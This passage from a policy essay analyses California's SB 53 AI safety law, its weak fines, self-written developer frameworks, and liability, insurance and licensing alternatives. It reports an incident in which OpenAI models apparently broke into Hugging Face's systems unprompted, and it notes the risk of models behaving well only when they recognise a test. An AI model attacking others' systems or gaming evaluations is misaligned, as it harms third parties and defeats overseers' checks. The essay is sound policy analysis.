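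A count of zero in that summary would show only that developers had reported nothing. It could be accurate even for a year in which models from three companies broke into other organisations' systems. A count of one or two would be more informative, but because there are so few large developers, the office might withhold most details to keep the reports anonymous.

Published frameworks are the easiest part of the law to check. But according to the Cal OES website, major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, so their existence doesn't show what SB 53 changed. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has a framework, but checking whether the company follows it usually requires access to its internal records.

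Officials seem to be building the capacity to look for violations. Attorney General Rob Bonta was creating an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August, seven months after the law took effect, Snow said his office was still writing procedures for responding to AI incidents and had begun briefing developers on what they must report.

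Bonta has since announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. If the incident was not reportable, he would need another basis for a case under SB 53, such as a broken promise in OpenAI's framework or a misleading statement about risk, or he could use a different law. Other states do not need SB 53 to question the company. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, is leading 15 states that have demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

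### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation of an SB 53 violation came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the "high" level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

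OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The Midas Project answered that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

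The case depends on what OpenAI meant by its sentence. OpenAI kept its promise if its reading is correct, but if the Midas Project is correct, it violated SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards it had promised. Admitting the ambiguity helps OpenAI show good faith, but it also means the company benefits from its own unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would give developers a reason to write them more clearly.

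OpenAI might have avoided the dispute by amending the framework first. The law lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company may therefore be able to avoid a fine for breaking a promise by withdrawing the promise shortly beforehand and explaining why.

Bonta's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No official action on the complaint had become public by December. The office may have investigated in private, decided that OpenAI was right, or never taken it up. Without a public decision, other developers still don't know how the state will read an ambiguous framework.

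### Thirteen minutes of revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company earned about $75,500 a minute:

$1,000,000 / $75,500 ≈ 13 minutes.

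The fine is also small next to the gain from releasing a model early. If a new model raised OpenAI's revenue by 5% (an invented figure), each day of delay would cost about $5.4 million. Skipping a one-day safety test promised in the framework would then bring in more than five times the maximum fine for that violation.

Fortune reported that a case over GPT-5.3-Codex could bring millions of dollars in penalties, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. But the state would need to prove 100 separate violations, each at the maximum penalty, to reach even 1% of OpenAI's revenue for that quarter.

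An injunction would be a more serious threat, because a court order that delayed the same model by a week would cost OpenAI about $38 million. SB 53 does not expressly let Attorney General Bonta seek one. But California's general unfair competition law lets him ask a judge to stop unlawful business practices, and he could argue that violating SB 53 is one. He may also have some influence over OpenAI through an agreement tied to its restructuring as a for-profit company.

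### Reputation, employees and false statements

After the attack, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. It wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity, as well as monitoring for serious incidents during model training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules might be necessary but could also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

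Reputation can influence a developer only if people find out what happened. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published its account before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A less capable victim might have noticed nothing. OpenAI then let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behaviour as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem.

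Employees can fill some of these gaps. Many are willing to criticise their industry in public. In 2026, more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Reporting a specific incident is riskier, because it can reveal confidential information and identify the employee. SB 53 protects the safety staff most likely to know about such incidents, but other employees have less protection.

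SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The fine is again at most $1 million, but a false safety claim could also lead to investor lawsuits or to a consumer protection case like the one Texas brought over a medical AI company's claimed error rate.

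The companies could also be liable for the attacks. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that if a foreign state had hacked Hugging Face this way, it would probably have violated federal computer crime law. But that law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. A civil suit for negligence would be easier to bring. Bauer-Kahan asked the two companies' witnesses who should be liable when a model attacks without a human telling it to, and neither answered directly.

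### When companies write the standard

Most of SB 53's fines depend on promises that developers choose to make. A developer's safety framework must address every topic on the statutory list, so a developer that left out cybersecurity would violate the law. But SB 53 sets no minimum for how good the cybersecurity must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, slightly understated the law when he told Fortune that it requires "basically just" a voluntary safety plan of the company's choice and honesty about it.

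Holding developers to their own promises can penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until an outside laboratory has confirmed that it cannot help people make biological weapons, while a rival promises only to "consider whether further testing is appropriate". If both skip the outside test, the first has broken the law, but the rival has complied as long as someone at the company considered testing. The first developer could therefore reduce its risk of fines by copying the rival's wording.

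The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, KQED reported in July 2026. This doesn't prove that SB 53 caused the changes, since competition is an equally obvious reason to drop such commitments. But the law allows such changes as long as developers publish them and their reasons.

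Legislators wrote in the act's findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not make due care a legal duty. The advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should require developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and should let agencies set minimum standards.

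There is a reasonable case for letting companies write their own rules first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a conservative think tank's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), adds that developers have much of the relevant expertise, and that a state that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work. One co-author has since joined Anthropic and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI, but that doesn't change the merits of the argument. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and the Midas Project could not have made its complaint without one.

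The argument is strongest if the state uses what it learns. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, with government bodies checking companies' claims. In the law's first year, the evidence about the most important incidents did not come from its incident reports, and outside researchers could check only what OpenAI let them see.

Governor Gavin Newsom has now accepted much of this criticism. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, he asked for advice on independent verification of frameworks and on adding loss-of-control incidents to the list that developers must report. The resulting recommendations appeared in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that the state, not companies, set baseline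 safety standards, with independent testing throughout a model's development. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown.

State standards would end the advantage of a vague framework, since every developer would have to meet the same minimum. Officials would also have to decide how much testing is enough, which SB 53 left to the companies. The recommendations are not yet law. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, and a faster start normally needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If a bill passed by an ordinary majority in 2027, developers would therefore follow their own standards until at least January 2028.

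## Whether the lessons apply to higher-stakes AI

California's November recommendations would let the state test frontier models and order a shutdown before a model hurts anyone. Illinois's biometric law instead lets people sue after a company has broken it. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after harm with safety rules that apply beforehand. His paper, which a law journal published in 1984, gives four tests for choosing between them:

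1. Who knows more about the risk, the government or the company? A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to use what it knows, so lawsuits work better when the company is better informed.
2. Could the company pay for all the harm? If not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak.
3. Would anyone sue? Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little.
4. What does each system cost to run? A regulator has to check companies every year, while most of the cost of lawsuits arises only after someone is hurt.

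Shavell concluded that governments are broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and to regulate serious dangers to health or the environment directly. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), uses a mathematical model to show that liability and regulation each fail in their own way, so using both is generally better.

### Three kinds of harm

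| Test | Biased hiring tool | Unlawful face scanning | Catastrophic AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | The vendor and the employer, if they check | The company | The developer about its model, the government about some threats |
| Could the company pay? | Usually | Usually, but Clearview could not | No |
| Would anyone sue? | Rarely, because applicants lack evidence | Often, if people know about the scan | Perhaps, if someone can trace the cause |
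| Which system is cheaper to run? | Probably regulation, because comparing groups is simple | Unclear, because lawsuits need no agency but involve large legal fees | Lawsuits, but the saving is small compared with the harm |

Companies usually know more about their software than officials do, which favours lawsuits. But some companies prefer not to know, because an employer that never compares men's and women's scores has no bad result to disclose. The developer of a frontier model knows the most about it, though the government may know more about biological weapons or foreign hackers. Sometimes nobody knows enough, as when OpenAI took days to connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face.

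BIPA overcame people's reluctance to sue by offering a fixed sum without proof of loss, and it produced more than 1,700 suits in under five years. The same method would work badly for a catastrophe. A developer that skips a safety test may endanger millions of people before there is any victim who could claim $1,000. If a terrorist later used the model to make a virus, the victims would have to find out which model the terrorist had used and prove that the skipped test mattered.

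The tests therefore support different combinations of lawsuits and regulation for different harms. Lawsuits work well for face scans that people know about. Job applicants need a regulator to obtain the data on a hiring tool, and could then use that data to sue. The case for setting rules in advance is strongest for catastrophes, mainly because no company could pay for the damage.

### When a company cannot pay

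Suppose a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than everything it has, so its own expected loss is at most

1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

If a safety measure would remove the risk for $300 million a year, society should want it, but the developer would save money by doing without it. If victims have only an even chance of winning in court, the developer's expected loss falls to $50 million, and the gap between its interests and society's widens.

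A fine after the disaster has the same limit, because a state can't collect from a bankrupt company. A fine before a disaster, for skipping the safety measure, avoids this because the company can still pay. But if officials had a 50% chance of catching the violation, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to deter it, and SB 53's maximum is $1 million.

Regulation costs more to run than liability. A regulator that employed 100 engineers at $1 million each would spend $100 million a year, even in years without a disaster. In this example, it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by more than a tenth, before counting what companies spend on compliance. Shavell later listed the costs of liability as lawyers, litigants' time and courts. These would be close to zero in most years, but liability would also provide almost no protection from a company that could not pay damages.

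### What is easier at the frontier

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, few enough that a regulator could visit all of them every year. By contrast, New York City's department reviewed 32 companies under its hiring law and still does not know how many employers the law covers.

Frontier developers can also afford to comply. A $10 million yearly audit would cost 2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the market leaders. But their wealth also makes small fines ineffective and lets them pay for long lawsuits.

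Numerical thresholds help too. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes computing power as relatively easy to define, measure and verify. It is easier to measure than the weight a recruiter gives a score, but Ball and Ramakrishnan show that the count can still be ambiguous. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to have older models write its training material. The model is above the legal threshold if both count, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but below it if only the first does.

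The threshold may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Caputo (2025) warned that rules designed around ever-larger initial training runs would work less well as companies found other ways to improve their models. These problems matter most for smaller models, because a developer that trains the largest models will probably cross the threshold however officials count operations.

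### What is harder at the frontier

The most dangerous model may be one that has not been released to the public. The state laws require developers to publish a report on a new model when they release it, but for internal use, officials receive only confidential summaries of the risks. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

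*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public criticism often makes companies fix released products, but outsiders can't criticise a model they don't know about. It also finds the legal boundary between "research" and "deployment" unclear. A developer could perhaps say a model is still under research even if it writes much of the company's code.

Recent reporting makes this gap more serious. Axios journalist Madison Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. She reported that many employees at the two companies doubted their strongest internal models could ever be safe to release. Employees' fears are not test results, but few other people have access to the models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

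Rare harms also make it difficult to tell whether a law works. If the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one is 99.0%, and a law that halves the risk raises that chance to 99.5%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be little evidence that the law works. Officials could learn much more from near misses, but SB 53 mostly requires reports only after death or injury.

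AI expertise is scarce and expensive. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) uses about $1 million a year as its benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. California's analysts estimated that enforcing SB 53 might cost the attorney general a few hundred thousand dollars a year, less than one such salary. Thomas thinks the best base for a regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates models. He thinks the federal securities regulator lacks the skills and security clearances for dangerous biological and cyber tests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also calls existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks.

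Thomas is arguing for a new body, so he has a reason to emphasise the weakness of existing ones. But his point about pay would apply to any public agency competing with AI companies for staff.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI developers based on their spending rather than the characteristics of individual models. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. That includes a start-up that spends that much but has little revenue, which the current state laws treat as a small developer.

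The company would report dangerous new capabilities at regular intervals, whether or not it had released a model, so officials would not have to decide when an update becomes a "new" model. The rules could also cover risks outside any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a spy stealing a training method.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against applying the law only after a developer finds a dangerous ability, because that would give developers a reason not to look for one. New York City's hiring law gives employers a similar reason to avoid an audit if they fear a bad result.

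Companies might try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in such a small industry. They have no good answer for what to do if many small companies can build dangerous models. If developers far below the threshold started to cause serious incidents, regulating only the largest companies would not be enough.

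### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for applying this rule to advanced AI, with compulsory insurance and extra damages after near misses. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then seek damages without proving that OpenAI was negligent.

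Damages after near misses could correct for a company's inability to pay. In the example above, $900 million of the yearly expected loss falls on other people. If the same carelessness also had a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a small incident, a $9 billion award after each incident would make up the difference:

1/10 × $9 billion = $900 million.

A company worth $100 billion could pay a $9 billion punitive award. But to set the amount, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. If the incident did $1 million of damage, this award would be 9,000 times the loss. Congress could try to set the amount by statute, though companies would surely challenge it.

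Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk in advance, and an insurer might charge less to one that took precautions. But an insurer that, like the developer, can't pay a $1 trillion claim has too little reason to worry about the worst cases. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. It requires plant operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but caps their total liability. The case for strict liability would be much weaker if insurers refused to cover catastrophic AI risks, or charged careful and careless developers the same price.

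### Licences and mandatory tests

Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Sponsor | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
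| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests also apply before internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem of secret models. It would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow. The power to issue emergency halts would start almost immediately, but most of the Act's provisions would start 18 months after it was enacted. If Congress enacted it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, by which time the tests might be out of date.

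None of the three would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft would, in return for a federal duty of care and a power to block models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Other members of Congress want parts of the same system. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

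Thomas would give most of the work to an industry-funded body under government supervision, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its staff would examine internal models as well as released ones. A levy on computing providers would fund it, so examiners would not depend on fees from the companies they examined. Gujarat's pollution regulator paid auditors from a central fund for the same reason, and they reported more truthfully after this and several other changes.

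The danger is that the industry would control its own regulator. Thomas proposes a board with a majority of independent members and a government supervisor that could impose rules itself. Graham Steele (2026), who drew lessons from financial regulation in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for such bodies but does not think they should replace public oversight. The Trump administration drafted an order to create such a body, but the order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

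All of these plans depend on tests that can identify a dangerous model. If models that passed later caused serious incidents, or behaved well only because they recognised the test, approval could create false confidence. Long delays would also count against licensing if no dangers were found.

### Existing law and voluntary promises

Governor Youngkin relied on existing law when he vetoed Virginia's AI bill. The Trump administration has taken a related position on frontier AI. In September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

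*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31. The six companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that publicly promised an audit and never hired an auditor might face a deception claim under state consumer law, but one that hired a lenient auditor would have kept its promise.

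The government has stopped an AI model without needing an AI statute. Thomas recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model soon after release. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations, and the companies had no published safety standard to meet.

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of this position. If California's attorney general can punish or prevent such attacks under general laws, the case for new laws weakens. If he can't because nobody intended the attack, supporters of existing law will have to explain who should have stopped it. ARI already objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

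### Making society more resilient

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by fixing vulnerable software or keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world.

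*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives evidence for this slower pace. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Such failures make hospitals cautious about new systems. AI companies can use a new model in their own research much sooner, so this evidence applies less to internal use.

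The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises the essay's policy argument as a warning that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI is an ordinary technology. She replies that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology has. The disagreement is partly about how much society should spend on a danger that may never arrive. Resilience measures such as better software security are attractive because they are useful whether or not it does.

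Preparation also makes it less serious when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. If preparation cut the harm in the earlier example from $1 trillion to $200 billion, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. A developer worth $100 billion would still expect to lose at most $100 million a year, so lawsuits would give it no more reason to be careful than before. But victims could recover up to half of their losses, instead of a tenth.

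But *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that organisations invest too little in resilience because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. It suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, with shared procedures and commitments made before an emergency. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

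Requiring organisations to be resilient would bring back the enforcement problem of the hiring law. A state can inspect ten developers, but it would struggle to check the defences of every hospital, water company and small business. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without help from OpenAI, which supports the case for good defences. If AI attacks began to defeat well-prepared organisations, or a model helped someone release a disease faster than vaccines could follow, resilience alone would not be enough.
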